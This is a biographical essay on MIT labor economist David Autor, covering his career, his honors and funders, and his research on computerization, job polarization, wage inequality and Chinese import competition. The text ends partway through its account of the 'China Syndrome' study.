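# David Autor: career, collaborators and positions on technology, trade and work

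## From software and teaching to a doctorate in public policy, to 1999

David Autor is an American economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he has taught since 1999 and has headed the economics department since July 2026. He became known for research on how computers, and later Chinese imports, affected American workers' jobs and pay, and in recent years he has turned to artificial intelligence. His field is labor economics, the study of employment, wages and how workers and employers find each other. In a 2025 Social Science Bites podcast interview, *David Autor on the Labor Market*, he explained that labor economists care a great deal about distribution because a labor market can look healthy on average while some people do very badly. Much of his work concerns workers without a four-year college degree, who make up about 60 percent of the American workforce.

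Autor came to economics late. He finished college without taking a class in it because he thought the subject was "kind of about money", as he put it in Clement's *Interview with David Autor* (2016).

### Programming, odd jobs and psychology

Autor taught himself to program in high school on a Radio Shack TRS-80, an early personal computer, according to *Late Bloomer* (Wellisz 2017), a profile in the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He enrolled at Columbia University in New York and dropped out after three semesters. In *Can Labor Markets Save Capitalism*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, he said his jobs outside universities had included McDonald's, a pizza place, temporary office work, and assembling integrated circuits by hand, until his boss fired him for wearing nail polish around the chips.

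His steadier work was in Boston, his hometown, where he started as an administrative assistant in a hospital and became a software developer there. He then joined a friend's consulting practice, where he built databases for banks, among other things. He later studied two of the settings from his early jobs. Much of his doctoral thesis is about temporary-help agencies, and his 2002 study with Richard Murnane and Frank Levy took place at a bank.

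He went back to college at Tufts University, outside Boston, and graduated in 1989 with a degree in psychology and a concentration in computer science, as Autor (2026) records in his curriculum vitae. He had planned to become a clinical psychologist and published research in that field as an undergraduate, but by graduation he had given up on the plan. He liked the questions psychologists asked but not their methods or their answers. He also enjoyed the puzzles of computer science, but they did not lead to the social problems he cared about.

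### Teaching in San Francisco and South Africa

With no firm plan, he drove across the country in a $250 Dodge Colt. On the way he heard that a Black Methodist church in San Francisco was opening a center to teach computer skills to poor children and adults. The program, called Computers and You, was in the Tenderloin, a rough district, and Apple and other Silicon Valley companies funded it. Autor volunteered there and soon became its educational director. He taught, raised money, did outreach and spent many hours repairing broken machines that people around the Bay Area had donated.

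After that he went to South Africa. In another podcast, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on pandemic paradoxes, labor market myths, and ‘cowboy capitalism’*, he described volunteering there with "the non-racial trade union", again teaching computer skills. His stay was probably short, though sources differ. According to his MIT department biography, *David H. Autor*, he spent three years in San Francisco and South Africa combined, while Wellisz writes that he spent three years in California alone. Autor left Tufts in 1989 and finished a master's degree in June 1994, which leaves only about three years for both places if the master's took the usual two.

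Some of what he learned from teaching was discouraging. He told McKinsey Global Institute that poor schooling in childhood "stands in the way of everything else" and is hard to make up for in adults. In both places, and especially in South Africa, he had met people who were bright and well-spoken but struggled with the analytical reasoning and written communication that many jobs demanded, which a computer course could not fix. He also came to think that his students wanted a decent job and a stable life they could pass on to their children, and that the economic system needed repair more than overturning.

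The program's staff believed that the tools of work were changing and that poor people lacked access to them, but Autor has said he does not think they knew whether their classes did any good. He wanted to find out whether that kind of work was useful at all, which he could not learn by teaching more classes.

### The Kennedy School

Autor chose the Kennedy School, Harvard University's school of government and public policy, for practical reasons. He had toyed with the idea of medical school and wanted further training but did not know what kind. He thought that his several years of social service would make him a strong candidate for a master's in public policy. Once there, he decided to study technology and inequality and applied to stay on for the doctorate.

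A doctorate in public policy is a research degree in which students learn to analyze social problems and government programs with tools from several disciplines, mainly economics, statistics and political science. They usually study less pure economic theory than students in an economics department, but Harvard's program required advanced courses in economics and statistics. The economics courses changed Autor's plans. They addressed the social questions that had drawn him to psychology, using methods he respected. He recalled to Wellisz that his reaction was, "Why didn't anyone ever tell me about this?"

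Autor struggled with the mathematics. He told Clement that he sat in second-semester calculus with Harvard undergraduates at the age of 30, and Freakonomics Radio's *What’s Impacting American Workers?* gives his age at his first economics class as 29. Sources disagree about when he was born. Wellisz gave his age as 53 in late 2017, which implies a birth year of about 1964, while some reference works give 1967. If he had been born in 1967, he would have turned 30 only in 1997, late to be taking that course for a doctorate he finished in 1999, so 1964 fits better.

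Autor's two most important teachers were Richard Murnane and Lawrence Katz. Murnane taught him at Harvard and noticed his curiosity. Murnane thought Autor's psychology degree was an advantage because it gave him a wider view of a problem than students who had studied only economics. Katz, a Harvard labor economist, chaired Autor's thesis committee and wrote the first of the thesis's three essays with him and Alan Krueger, another labor economist. Scott, in *David Autor, Labor Economist, MIT*, counts Katz and Krueger as Autor's mentors and thinks the experience changed how Autor saw mentoring.

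### Computers and the college wage premium

When Autor arrived, labor economists were focused on the college wage premium, which is how much more workers with a college degree earn than workers without one. It had risen steeply in the 1980s even though the supply of graduates had grown enormously, and economists disagreed about why. Some blamed trade, since imports from poorer countries compete with goods that less-educated Americans make. Others blamed the decline of unions. A third explanation was "skill-biased technological change", meaning new technology that raises employers' demand for educated workers relative to everyone else, with the computer as the obvious candidate.

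By about 2000, trade economists and labor economists, using different approaches, had agreed that globalization was not a major cause of rising wage inequality. Autor absorbed that consensus as a student and still thinks it was right for its period, but the data behind it ended in the early 1990s, before most of the growth in Chinese imports. He learned from this to keep rival explanations in view in his own research on technology, and he has included trade in his graduate labor course since he arrived at MIT.

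Autor also had a reservation about the technology research. He admired Krueger's well-known paper on the earnings of people who used computers at work, but thought its focus was slightly off. A computer can transform the job of someone who never touches one, and skill in operating the machine may matter less than which human abilities it replaces and which it makes more valuable.

The paper that Autor, Katz and Krueger published in 1998, "Computing Inequality", went some way around the first of these problems by comparing whole industries. Autor (1999), in *Essays on the Changing Labor Market*, his summary of the thesis, lays out its steps. It opens with the wages and numbers of American workers by education from 1940 to 1996, read through a simple model of supply and demand. In its standard form the model is

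log W = (1/σ) × (D − log N)

where W is the wage of college workers relative to high-school workers, N is their relative number, D is employers' relative demand for them, and σ is a positive number for how easily employers can swap one group for the other. Rearranged, D = log N + σ log W. Between 1950 and 1996 log W rose by 0.25, which means that the college wage went up by about 28 percent relative to the high-school wage. Over the same years the graduates' share of employment more than tripled. With both terms on the right going up, demand must have gone up as well, whatever the value of σ. Economists often describe this as a race between education, which supplies graduates, and technology, which creates the demand for them. "Education race" is also the name of the first of four frameworks in Autor's much later review of the subject, which Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines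 the evolution of economic thought* summarizes.

Demand for graduates grew steadily over five decades, but that alone does not show that computers were responsible. If they were, demand should have grown faster as computers spread. The aggregate evidence for this was unclear, because growth looked unusually fast in the 1980s and then slowed considerably in the 1990s. Autor and his co-authors found a clearer change within industries. An economy can employ more graduates because industries that rely on them expand, or because the typical industry hires a larger share of them. The second process sped up from the 1960s to the 1970s and stayed fast afterwards.

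They then asked which industries were changing their hiring most. They measured computer use with special questionnaires that the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, had added in October 1984, 1989 and 1993. Autor had already used the same survey in his 1994 master's thesis to chart the effects of the computer revolution. They combined the computer-use answers with industry data for 1960 to 1990 on the workforce, capital equipment, research spending and computer investment, and for manufacturing also on imports and foreign outsourcing. Industries with more computers shifted toward educated workers faster, both in manufacturing and outside it. After accounting for computer investment, they found that import competition and outsourcing predicted little of this shift.

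Their main estimate is that computerization can "account" for about 40 percent of the acceleration in this skill upgrading between the 1960s and the 1970s. In manufacturing, it accounts for 35 percent of a further acceleration between the 1970s and the 1980s. The 40 percent figure is a share of the acceleration within industries and does not mean that computers caused 40 percent of the rise in the college wage premium.

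Autor put the word "account" in quotation marks and wrote that a causal reading might not be appropriate. Computer-intensive industries had faster skill upgrading in each of the decades studied, including years before most offices had desktop computers, so perhaps the industries that bought computers were those already hiring graduates. The paper firmly concluded only that whatever was driving the change was concentrated in the most computer-intensive parts of the economy. The supply of graduates, globalization and labor market institutions could also have moved the premium. The paper also left open what the computers were doing in those workplaces, which Autor later studied with Levy and Murnane.

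### Why temporary-help firms train people for free

The second essay is about why temporary-help firms give workers free training, a puzzle Autor was well placed to notice because he had taught computer classes. In 1994 about three quarters of American temporary-help establishments offered free training in portable skills, especially computer skills, and workers did not have to sign anything in return. This contradicts standard theory, in which a firm that pays for general training should expect to lose its investment because workers can take their skills to any other employer. In a competitive market, the workers should therefore bear the cost.

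Autor did some of the research in person, registering as an applicant at one agency to see how the interviews went. His explanation, which he developed as a formal model, is that the training also sorts workers by ability. Workers have some idea of how quickly they learn, but the agency at first does not. Training is worth more to quick learners, so an agency that offers it with a somewhat lower starting wage attracts people who expect to benefit from it and move on to a better permanent job. Those who doubt their ability go elsewhere for a higher wage. The agency then watches its trainees, learns who is good before other employers do, and profits from that knowledge until those employers learn it too.

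Counterintuitively, the model implies that tougher competition between agencies should produce more free training. An agency with some power over wages gives less training than would be best for it and its workers combined, because it ignores the workers' share of the gain. When rivals force it to treat workers better, extra training is an efficient way to do so because it also raises output.

Autor tested these predictions on a confidential government survey of pay and training in the industry. Agencies that trained workers paid slightly less, as the model predicts. In less concentrated local markets, training was more common and the wage gap between agencies with and without it was smaller. In his own national survey, agencies that offered training were choosier about whom they hired and placed more of their workers in permanent jobs. Several separate predictions held up, which supports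 the model better than a single correlation would. Autor cautioned, though, that training used to screen workers can be very common without teaching them much.

In the third essay, Autor proposes that court rulings made employers keener to buy the information agencies gather about who is a good worker. Under the traditional American rule of employment at will, an employer could dismiss anyone at any time for any reason. Between 1973 and 1995 courts in 46 states adopted exceptions to the rule, and over the same period temporary-help employment grew by about 11 percent a year. Under one exception, an employer's conduct or policies could amount to an implied promise of continued employment. A temp could hardly claim such a promise, so hiring temps became a way to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

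Because states adopted the exceptions at different times, Autor could compare them before and after. Temporary-help employment grew about 20 percent relative to trend in the one to five years after a state recognized the implied contract. Two other exceptions, which he expected from his reading of the law to matter little to temp agencies, showed no effect. This contrast makes the result the most persuasive causal evidence in the thesis, because a general trend in the adopting states would not easily explain why only one kind of ruling was associated with the growth. He estimated that the rulings had added between 291,000 and 399,000 temporary workers on an average day in 1998. He did not conclude that the courts had been wrong, because workers may have gained more from protection against arbitrary dismissal than they lost.

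### The offer from MIT

Autor received his doctorate in June 1999 and entered the economics job market, though he did not think he was qualified for it. He assumed that a department like MIT's would not take a public policy graduate seriously. When Olivier Blanchard, then chair of the department and later chief economist of the IMF, called to offer him a job, Autor was so surprised that at first he did not want to come to the phone. He told Wellisz that he felt like the luckiest person in the profession and also like "a complete poseur".

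Blanchard agreed that Autor was an unusual hire for MIT. He said the department hired him for his sense of purpose, his real talent and the seriousness of his work.

The first couple of years were still hard. Autor felt he lacked the theoretical grounding his colleagues took for granted, and the department assigned him an undergraduate course in macroeconomic theory, which he doubted he was fit to teach. He decided that teaching it would be a good way to learn the subject.

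## Posts at MIT and the NBER, the journal editorship, and honors

Autor joined MIT in 1999 and has stayed there, despite any doubts he had about belonging. He got tenure in 2005 and became a full professor in 2008. He also edited a journal for six years and spent about eight helping to run the department he now heads.

### Ranks and chairs at MIT

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Assistant professor |
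| 2003 | Associate professor, without tenure |
| 2005 | Associate professor with tenure |
| 2008 | Full professor |
| 2016–2024 | Ford Professor of Economics |
| July 2024 | First Daniel (1972) and Gail Rubinfeld Professor in Economics |
| July 1, 2026 | Head of the Department of Economics |

The dates up to 2024 come from Autor's curriculum vitae of December 2025 (Autor, 2025), and the last date comes from *David Autor named head of the Department of Economics* (Daniel, 2026).

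The Ford and Rubinfeld professorships are endowed chairs. A donor gives the university a large sum, which it invests, and the income helps pay one professor's salary and research costs. The professor's title includes the donor's name. Because the university spends only the income, the chair passes to someone else after its holder leaves. A chair is mainly an honor for an economist who already has tenure, but it also gives the department money that would otherwise have to come from its ordinary budget.

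The year in Autor's title, the Daniel (1972) and Gail Rubinfeld Professor, is when Daniel Rubinfeld, an economist and emeritus law professor, earned his doctorate at MIT. A gift funds the senior professorship, with first preference for people in applied microeconomics, the study of how individual workers, households and firms behave. Jon Gruber, then head of the economics department, welcomed the money as help with the fast-growing costs of research, according to MIT News' *David Autor named the inaugural Daniel (1972) and Gail Rubinfeld Professor*.

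Many biographies still call Autor the Ford Professor of Economics, which is out of date. The title appears in the NOMIS Foundation's *David Autor*, a profile by one of his funders, and the NBER was still using it in February 2026. MIT has more than one Ford chair, and Gruber, Autor's predecessor as head, now holds one of them.

Before he took over from Gruber, Autor was associate head of the department from 2010 to 2013, from 2014 to 2018 and again in 2020–21. Between terms, he spent a year as a visiting professor in Harvard's economics department. In 2021–22 he was a visiting professor of public policy at the Kennedy School, where he had finished his doctorate more than two decades earlier.

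### The National Bureau of Economic Research

In 1999 Autor also joined the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit body that links economists at many universities. Its members keep their university jobs and use the NBER to meet, run grants and circulate working papers, so other economists can read and criticize studies well before journals publish them. Most of the money comes from government agencies and private foundations. Outside the profession, people mostly know the NBER for deciding when American recessions begin and end. It bars policy recommendations from its working papers.

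Autor started at the NBER as a faculty research fellow and became a research associate in 2006. The NBER's president appoints fellows, who do not need tenure. Associates must have tenure and the approval of the board of directors, and Autor was promoted soon after he qualified. Neither rank is rare, as the NBER had 1,590 research associates and 318 fellows in 2026. His later posts set him apart more because they were leadership roles.

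Autor was associate director of the NBER's Disability Research Center from 2012 to 2016 and its director from 2016 to 2018. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits, funded the center. Autor had studied disability insurance for years, though this work is less well known than his other research. The U.S. program supports people who can no longer work because of a health problem, and applicants who work too much while waiting for a decision risk losing their claims. In 2010 he received a grant to study how that wait affects people's later employment and earnings.

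In 2017 he became co-director of Labor Studies, one of the NBER's 19 research programs. Program directors recommend new members, after consulting a committee of senior scholars, and organize meetings where economists present unfinished work. Jayachandran and Olken (2026), who direct the development economics program, count 1,972 working papers in that program alone between 2012 and 2025. A director of Labor Studies therefore sees much of the field's new research early.

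Autor no longer holds this post, although most of his biographies say that he does. His last co-director was Alexandre Mas of the University of California, Berkeley. NBER (2026) lists both as organizers of the program's meeting on April 3, and Daniel still called Autor co-director when announcing the headship in late June. By November, the NBER listed Lisa Kahn of the University of Rochester and Isaac Sorkin of Stanford University as co-directors. Autor may have stepped down because he was about to run a department, but Mas left too, so an ordinary change of leadership seems more likely.

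### Editing the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*

The American Economic Association, the main professional body for economists in the United States, has published the quarterly *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (JEP) since 1987. Economics has become so specialized that a trade economist may struggle to follow a paper on health insurance, so JEP articles explain or argue about a body of research in language that any economist and many students can read.

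At most academic journals, authors submit finished papers, and the editor sends each one to a few anonymous specialists, called referees, who check the methods and advise whether to publish. JEP's editors usually choose a topic first, ask someone to write about it, and then edit the draft themselves, for clarity as much as for accuracy. This makes JEP articles more readable, but they don't go through the same checks as refereed papers, and their authors have more room for judgment and opinion. This matters for reading Autor because one of his best-known essays on automation, "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?", appeared in JEP in 2015, just after he stopped editing the journal.

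Autor edited the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (JEP) from January 2009 to 2014. His curriculum vitae gives 2008 as the start, but the American Economic Association's *Editors* lists him from 2009 to 2014 and his predecessor, Andrei Shleifer, through 2008. In a note to an essay he wrote as editor, Autor also gave January 2009 as the start. The earlier date may be when he accepted the job or began preparing his first issues. Alan Krueger, his mentor and co-author from the Harvard years, edited JEP from 1996 to 2002.

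The biggest change in these years was that the association made the journal free, and anyone can now read every issue online. The journal aims to reach people outside a specialty, and free access probably did more for that than any single article could. The rest of the job was putting out issues steadily. The four issues of 2013 filled 976 pages, with regular features on the history of economic ideas and on further reading. Timothy Taylor, who was and still is the managing editor, wrote the reading column.

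JEP published its hundredth issue in the spring of 2012, and in *The Journal of Economic Perspectives at 100 (Issues)*, Autor asked what difference the journal had made. He offered only a "strong hunch" that the economics profession would be worse off without it, since nobody can observe a profession that never had it. He also wrote that as a graduate student he had found in JEP much of what he loved about economics, starting with "the clarity that pierces rhetoric to seek the core of a question". That fits his late start in economics, since JEP was the part of the literature written for people who were not already insiders.

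He later served the association as an elected member of its executive committee from 2015 to 2018 and as a vice president in 2022–23.

### The Task Force and the Stone Center

From 2018 to 2020 Autor co-directed the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, which brought engineers and social scientists together to study how new technology was changing jobs. He worked with David Mindell, an MIT engineer and historian of technology, and Elizabeth Reynolds, the task force's executive director. The three later published a book based on the project, *The Work of the Future: Building Better Jobs in an Age of Intelligent Machines*.

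The task force did not expect robots and AI to leave most people without work soon. It was more worried about the quality of the jobs that remained. American productivity had risen for decades while the pay of workers without degrees had barely moved, and other rich countries with the same technology had treated such workers better. In its final report, in November 2020, the task force therefore focused largely on institutions. It recommended more investment in training, including at community colleges, along with a higher minimum wage, better unemployment insurance and new ways for workers to organize. It also called for more federal research spending and a tax code that did less to favor machinery over labor. These recommendations fit the preference for repair over revolution that Autor had formed as a teacher.

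He now does this kind of work at MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, named after James and Cathleen Stone. He directs it with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson for research on how institutions affect prosperity. The center was a new MIT initiative in 2024 and took its present name in 2025. It grew out of a longer collaboration; in 2017, Autor, Acemoglu and John Van Reenen had already raised money for an MIT initiative on technology and the future of labor.

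Researchers at the MIT Stone Center study why good jobs have become scarcer for people without a college degree and what might reverse that. The center's *Meet the Team* page lists Autor's interests as globalization, inequality, the effects of technology on work, and "Applying AI to Extend Worker Expertise".

### Prizes, fellowships and who pays for them

Autor's first honors grew out of his thesis. In 2001 his study of court rulings and temporary-help employment won first prize in the Milken Institute's award for economic research. In 2003 the National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, a grant for promising younger faculty, to continue studying firms that act as intermediaries between workers and employers.

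In 2008 Autor won the Sherwin Rosen Prize, which the Society of Labor Economists gives for outstanding contributions to labor economics. It was the first award to mark him as a leader of his field. According to INOMICS's *Econ Awards*, other winners include Acemoglu in 2004 and Raj Chetty, known for his research on social mobility, in 2016. Autor won before publishing his main work on Chinese imports, so the prize was for his research on technology, wages and temporary work.

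By 2020 Autor's trade research was as prominent as his work on technology. That year the Heinz Family Foundation gave him a special award, on the 25th anniversary of its prizes, for changing how people understand the effects of globalization and technology on American workers. In 2025 Clarivate named him a Citation Laureate together with Lawrence Katz, his former thesis chair, for their analysis of wages, inequality, education and technological change, research they had begun in the 1990s. This honor did not cover his work on trade. Clarivate is a data company that tracks how often researchers cite each other's papers, and each year it gives the title to people whose influence it considers to be of Nobel Prize standard. The title does not mean that a Nobel Prize will follow, but it shows how heavily other economists rely on the work.

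Some of his other awards pay for research still to be done:

| Fellowship or award | Dates | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Carnegie Fellowship | 2019–2021 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Age differences between city and countryside, and their effect on the economy and politics |
| NOMIS Distinguished Scientist | 2023 | NOMIS Foundation, Switzerland | Whether new technologies make expertise more valuable or turn it into a cheap commodity |
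| AI2050 Senior Fellowship | 2024 | Schmidt Sciences | Automation and expertise |
| Technology and Society Visiting Fellowship | 2025–2027 | Google | AI and work |

In 2023 Autor was one of two researchers across all the sciences to receive the NOMIS award, and in 2024 he was one of five senior fellows Schmidt Sciences chose for AI2050. These awards and the Google fellowship show how far his research agenda has moved toward AI.

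Google had already given him a research grant in 2021, and IBM and Accenture had paid for earlier projects on technology and work. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. Much of the money for Autor's research on AI and automation has thus come from technology companies or from a fortune made at one. He lists these grants openly, and foundations without an AI business, such as Hewlett and Smith Richardson, have also funded this research, but the connection is still relevant when weighing what he says about AI.

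*The Economist* called Autor "The academic voice of the American worker" in 2019. Later that year, the comedian John Oliver called him a "Twerpy MIT Economist" in a television segment on automation. Autor cites both descriptions on his MIT Department of Economics page and says Oliver had "equal or greater justification". In August 2026, TIME included him in its list of the 100 most influential people in AI (*David Autor*, 2026).

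Autor once doubted that he was fit to teach an MIT undergraduate course, so his teaching awards may be the most surprising of his honors. In 2018 he became a MacVicar Faculty Fellow, an honor MIT gives for excellent undergraduate teaching. His undergraduate courses have included one applying microeconomic theory to public policy and one on experiments in economics. In 2025 the economics graduate students voted him both best instructor and "Wittiest Graduate Advisor".

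### Roles in December 2026

Autor is now head of the department, Rubinfeld Professor and co-director of the Stone Center. He remains a visiting fellow at Google, and Lichtenberg (2026) still used that title for him in October in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

His current advisory posts are harder to confirm, because people often leave such posts without an announcement. At the end of 2025 he listed himself as an adviser to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, and to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's initiative on opportunity and inclusive growth. He was also on the standing committee of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running academic review, and on the advisory board of the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research group that still had a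 profile of him on its website in June 2026. He probably still holds these posts. His seat on the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board is less certain. He joined in 2022, under President Biden, and gives no end date, but new administrations tend to choose their own advisers.

The headship will probably take up most of his time. Autor told Daniel that he wanted to maintain the standard of the faculty and students while "navigating budget tightening and a shifting political landscape". He also said he wanted to lead the department toward the new possibilities AI offers for teaching and research.

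## What computers and Chinese imports did to American jobs

Autor is best known for arguing that computers take over routine tasks and make the tasks left to people more valuable, and that imports from China did lasting harm to the areas of the United States that made the same goods. He developed both arguments with co-authors, and other economists dispute parts of each.

### Two floors of a bank

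To learn how computers were affecting the workplaces that bought them, Autor studied a large bank with Murnane, his former teacher, and Frank Levy, an MIT economist. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) calls it Cabot Bank, a pseudonym. In 1994 the bank began photographing checks digitally and using software to read the amounts. Over 15 months, the three held 25 interviews with workers and managers and observed each of two departments for about ten hours.

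Downstairs, the bank processed ordinary deposits, about 2.8 million checks a day. Under the old system, a "proof machine operator" removed staples, typed in the amount of each check, added up the deposit and looked for the mistake if the total was wrong. The software took over reading clearly written amounts, and managers split the rest of the work into three narrow jobs. Check preparers removed staples for $9.51 an hour. Keyers typed in the amounts the software could not read, and the best made $13.50 with bonuses for speed and accuracy. Image balancers, most of them former proof machine operators, tracked down errors for $11. The old job had paid $10.03 in the same 1998 dollars. The bank now needed 53 workers per million checks instead of 67, according to a shorter account the three wrote for the Boston Fed, also called *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002).

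Upstairs, clerks dealt with exceptions such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders and large checks with signatures to verify. Each clerk handled one kind of problem, so a single large check could send three clerks looking for the same piece of paper, and the customer might wrongly pay two fees. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work, then gave each clerk all the exceptions on a set of accounts. The staff needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530 before the imaging system was running, and to 470 a year after it started, so two thirds of the productivity gain came from the reorganization. Average pay went from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, although the earlier figure leaves out the better-paid fifth of the staff. Managers also started to recruit college graduates. The 180 lost positions disappeared through turnover, not layoffs, and nearly all had belonged to high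 school graduates.

According to the study, the software could read the amount on only about 57 percent of the checks the bank photographed downstairs in 1999. About 3 percent of checks were exceptions, which went upstairs under the old system too. These figures don't support Wellisz's retelling, in which the software could process 97 percent of checks and people handled the other 3 percent.

The same technology made jobs narrower downstairs and broader upstairs. Autor and two colleagues concluded that computers take over the tasks that programmers can reduce to rules, while managers have considerable freedom, at least in the short run, to decide how to combine the remaining tasks into jobs. Some other banks installed the same imaging system but kept the narrow jobs upstairs. The three researchers could not tell from one bank which outcome was more common, so they turned to national data.

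### Tasks across the whole economy

Economists had usually measured the skill a job requires by its workers' schooling. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, instead measured what those workers do. Here a task is a unit of work that produces output, and a skill is a worker's capability for performing tasks. Autor and Price (2013) spell out this distinction in an update of the paper, *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Nonroutine tasks can still be easy for people. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled check, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing so.

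| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and communicating | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: computers have little effect |

The authors put the idea into a simple equation for the output of the economy:

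Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is routine work by people, C is the work of computers, N is nonroutine work by people, and β is a number between 0 and 1 for how much nonroutine work matters. R and C are added because computers can do the same routine work as people. Pay for a unit of routine work therefore cannot stay above the price of having a computer do it, and falls as computers get cheaper. Firms respond by using more routine input in total, and computers supply all of the increase. N multiplies the rest, so each hour of nonroutine work produces more and earns more relative to routine work. Some workers switch to nonroutine work, where college graduates have an advantage.

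The authors used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook for which examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They picked one rating for each kind of task, but two for nonroutine thinking, one for analysis and one for dealing with people. They then matched the ratings to census and survey data on who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998. Some of the ratings are rough stand-ins, such as finger dexterity for routine manual work.

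The data mostly fit the theory. Industries that had relied heavily on routine tasks in 1960, before computers were common, later adopted more computers. Measured in percentiles of the 1960 workforce, the average American job rose 11.5 points in managing and communicating between 1970 and 1998 and fell 8.7 points in routine mental work. The shifts were small in the 1960s and biggest in the industries that computerized fastest. They also appeared among workers with the same education, especially high school graduates and people with some college, so the hiring of more college graduates probably wasn't the only cause. Jobs that kept the same title changed too. In 1976 a government career guide described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, but by 2000 they were also training new staff and doing research online.

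The paper's abstract says that task changes linked to computers explain 60 percent of the growth in demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998, but the estimates in the text vary by period and method. For the whole period, the authors could count only people moving between occupations, and the changes linked to computers explain 20 to 25 percent. The estimate for 1980 to 1998, which also includes changes within occupations, is 60 to 90 percent. In a 2001 draft, Autor and colleagues had put the share for 1970 to 1998 at 30 to 40 percent. The evidence that task content shifted is therefore much firmer than any single percentage. The authors called the exercise illustrative because it treats computers as the cause of the task changes, when firms in fact decide on both together.

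If computers replace bookkeepers and assembly workers but not managers or janitors, jobs should disappear from the middle of the pay scale. *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (2006), by Autor, Katz and Kearney, found this pattern, called job polarization, in the 1990s, when employment grew fastest in high-skill occupations and slowest in the middle. In 2011 Autor and Daron Acemoglu built a more general model in which tasks go to whichever workers or machines can do them most cheaply, so new technology can lower some workers' wages outright.

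### Computers or the minimum wage?

The main rival explanation for rising inequality is that policy and institutions changed. In *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, Card and DiNardo (2002) questioned whether computers explained the rise, because wage inequality stabilized in the 1990s even though computers kept improving. They thought most of the increase had been a one-time event in the early 1980s, caused mainly by the falling value of the minimum wage. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, so the lowest wages could drop further behind. Unions, which raise the pay of many low- and middle-wage workers, were also shrinking.

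Autor, Katz and Kearney replied in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008) by looking at the two halves of the wage scale separately. They compared a worker in the middle with one near the bottom, who earns more than only 10 percent of workers, and one near the top, who earns more than 90 percent. The gap between the middle and the bottom widened sharply in the early 1980s and then stopped growing or narrowed, much as Card and DiNardo's argument would suggest. But a minimum wage has little effect on pay above the middle, and among men the gap between the top and the middle grew by about 1 percent a year from 1980 to 2005, accounting for roughly 80 percent of the total increase in inequality.

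Autor and colleagues conceded that the minimum wage had contributed to inequality at the bottom of the wage scale in the 1980s and that demand for graduates had grown more slowly since about 1990. They had also argued in the 2006 paper that if a lower minimum wage was the main cause, employers should have hired relatively more low-wage workers in the 1980s, but the share of low-wage jobs fell. These points are strong evidence that the minimum wage was not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against blaming the decline of unions, which could have held down wages in the middle and so widened the gap with the top.

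Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) later challenged the task explanation itself in *Don't Blame the Robots*, working partly with data and programs from Autor. They found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since at least 1950, both in decades when inequality rose and in decades when it fell. In the 2000s only low-wage occupations increased their share of employment, so polarization could not explain that decade's wages. They also found little connection between which occupations grew and which got raises. In service occupations such as food preparation and child care, nearly all the wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of jobs was flat. In the 2000s their share rose and wages fell. A large and growing part of the increase in inequality was among people in the same occupation, which a theory about movement between occupations cannot easily explain.

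This evidence weakens the task framework as a theory of wages more than it weakens the 2003 findings about what people do at work. Mishel and colleagues said they had no strong view on whether computers had caused job polarization, and they set out their own explanation of inequality elsewhere. The 2006 model allows for falling pay at the bottom, because people who lose routine jobs compete for work as cleaners or waiters, but this flexibility means it makes no firm prediction about low wages. Autor later moved closer to the critics on this point, writing in his 2015 essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that job polarization would not generally lead to wage polarization.

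### How Chinese imports reached local labor markets

The effects of technology and trade on jobs can be hard to tell apart. Once Cabot Bank's checks were digital images, workers could key in the amounts from anywhere, and Autor and his colleagues expected some of that work to go abroad. The effects of imported goods are easier to study because the American factories that compete with those goods cluster in particular places.

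China's share of world manufacturing rose from 4 percent in 1991 to 24 percent in 2012, as Wellisz notes, and grew faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor studied the effects with David Dorn of the University of Zurich and Gordon Hanson, then at the University of California, San Diego. Their 2013 article, "The China Syndrome", divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local labor market.

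They began by measuring how exposed each zone was. No one records which imports compete with which town, so they split up the national increase in Chinese imports, industry by industry, according to where the industry's American workers were:

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's US workers × rise in Chinese imports) ÷ all workers in the zone

If furniture imports rise by $1 billion and a zone has 2 percent of the country's furniture workers, the zone's share is $20 million. If 20,000 people work there across all industries, its exposure rises by $1,000 per worker.

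Comparing exposure with job losses could be misleading. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both China and North Carolina, so imports and local jobs rise together, hiding any harm from Chinese competition. Autor and his coauthors therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts Chinese imports but should have no other connection to local American jobs. They chose the growth of Chinese sales in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If China sells more furniture in all of these countries, the likely reason is that Chinese factories have become more productive or trade barriers have fallen, not that America is having a housing boom. The instrument also uses the location of industries ten years earlier, before firms could have adjusted to the imports.

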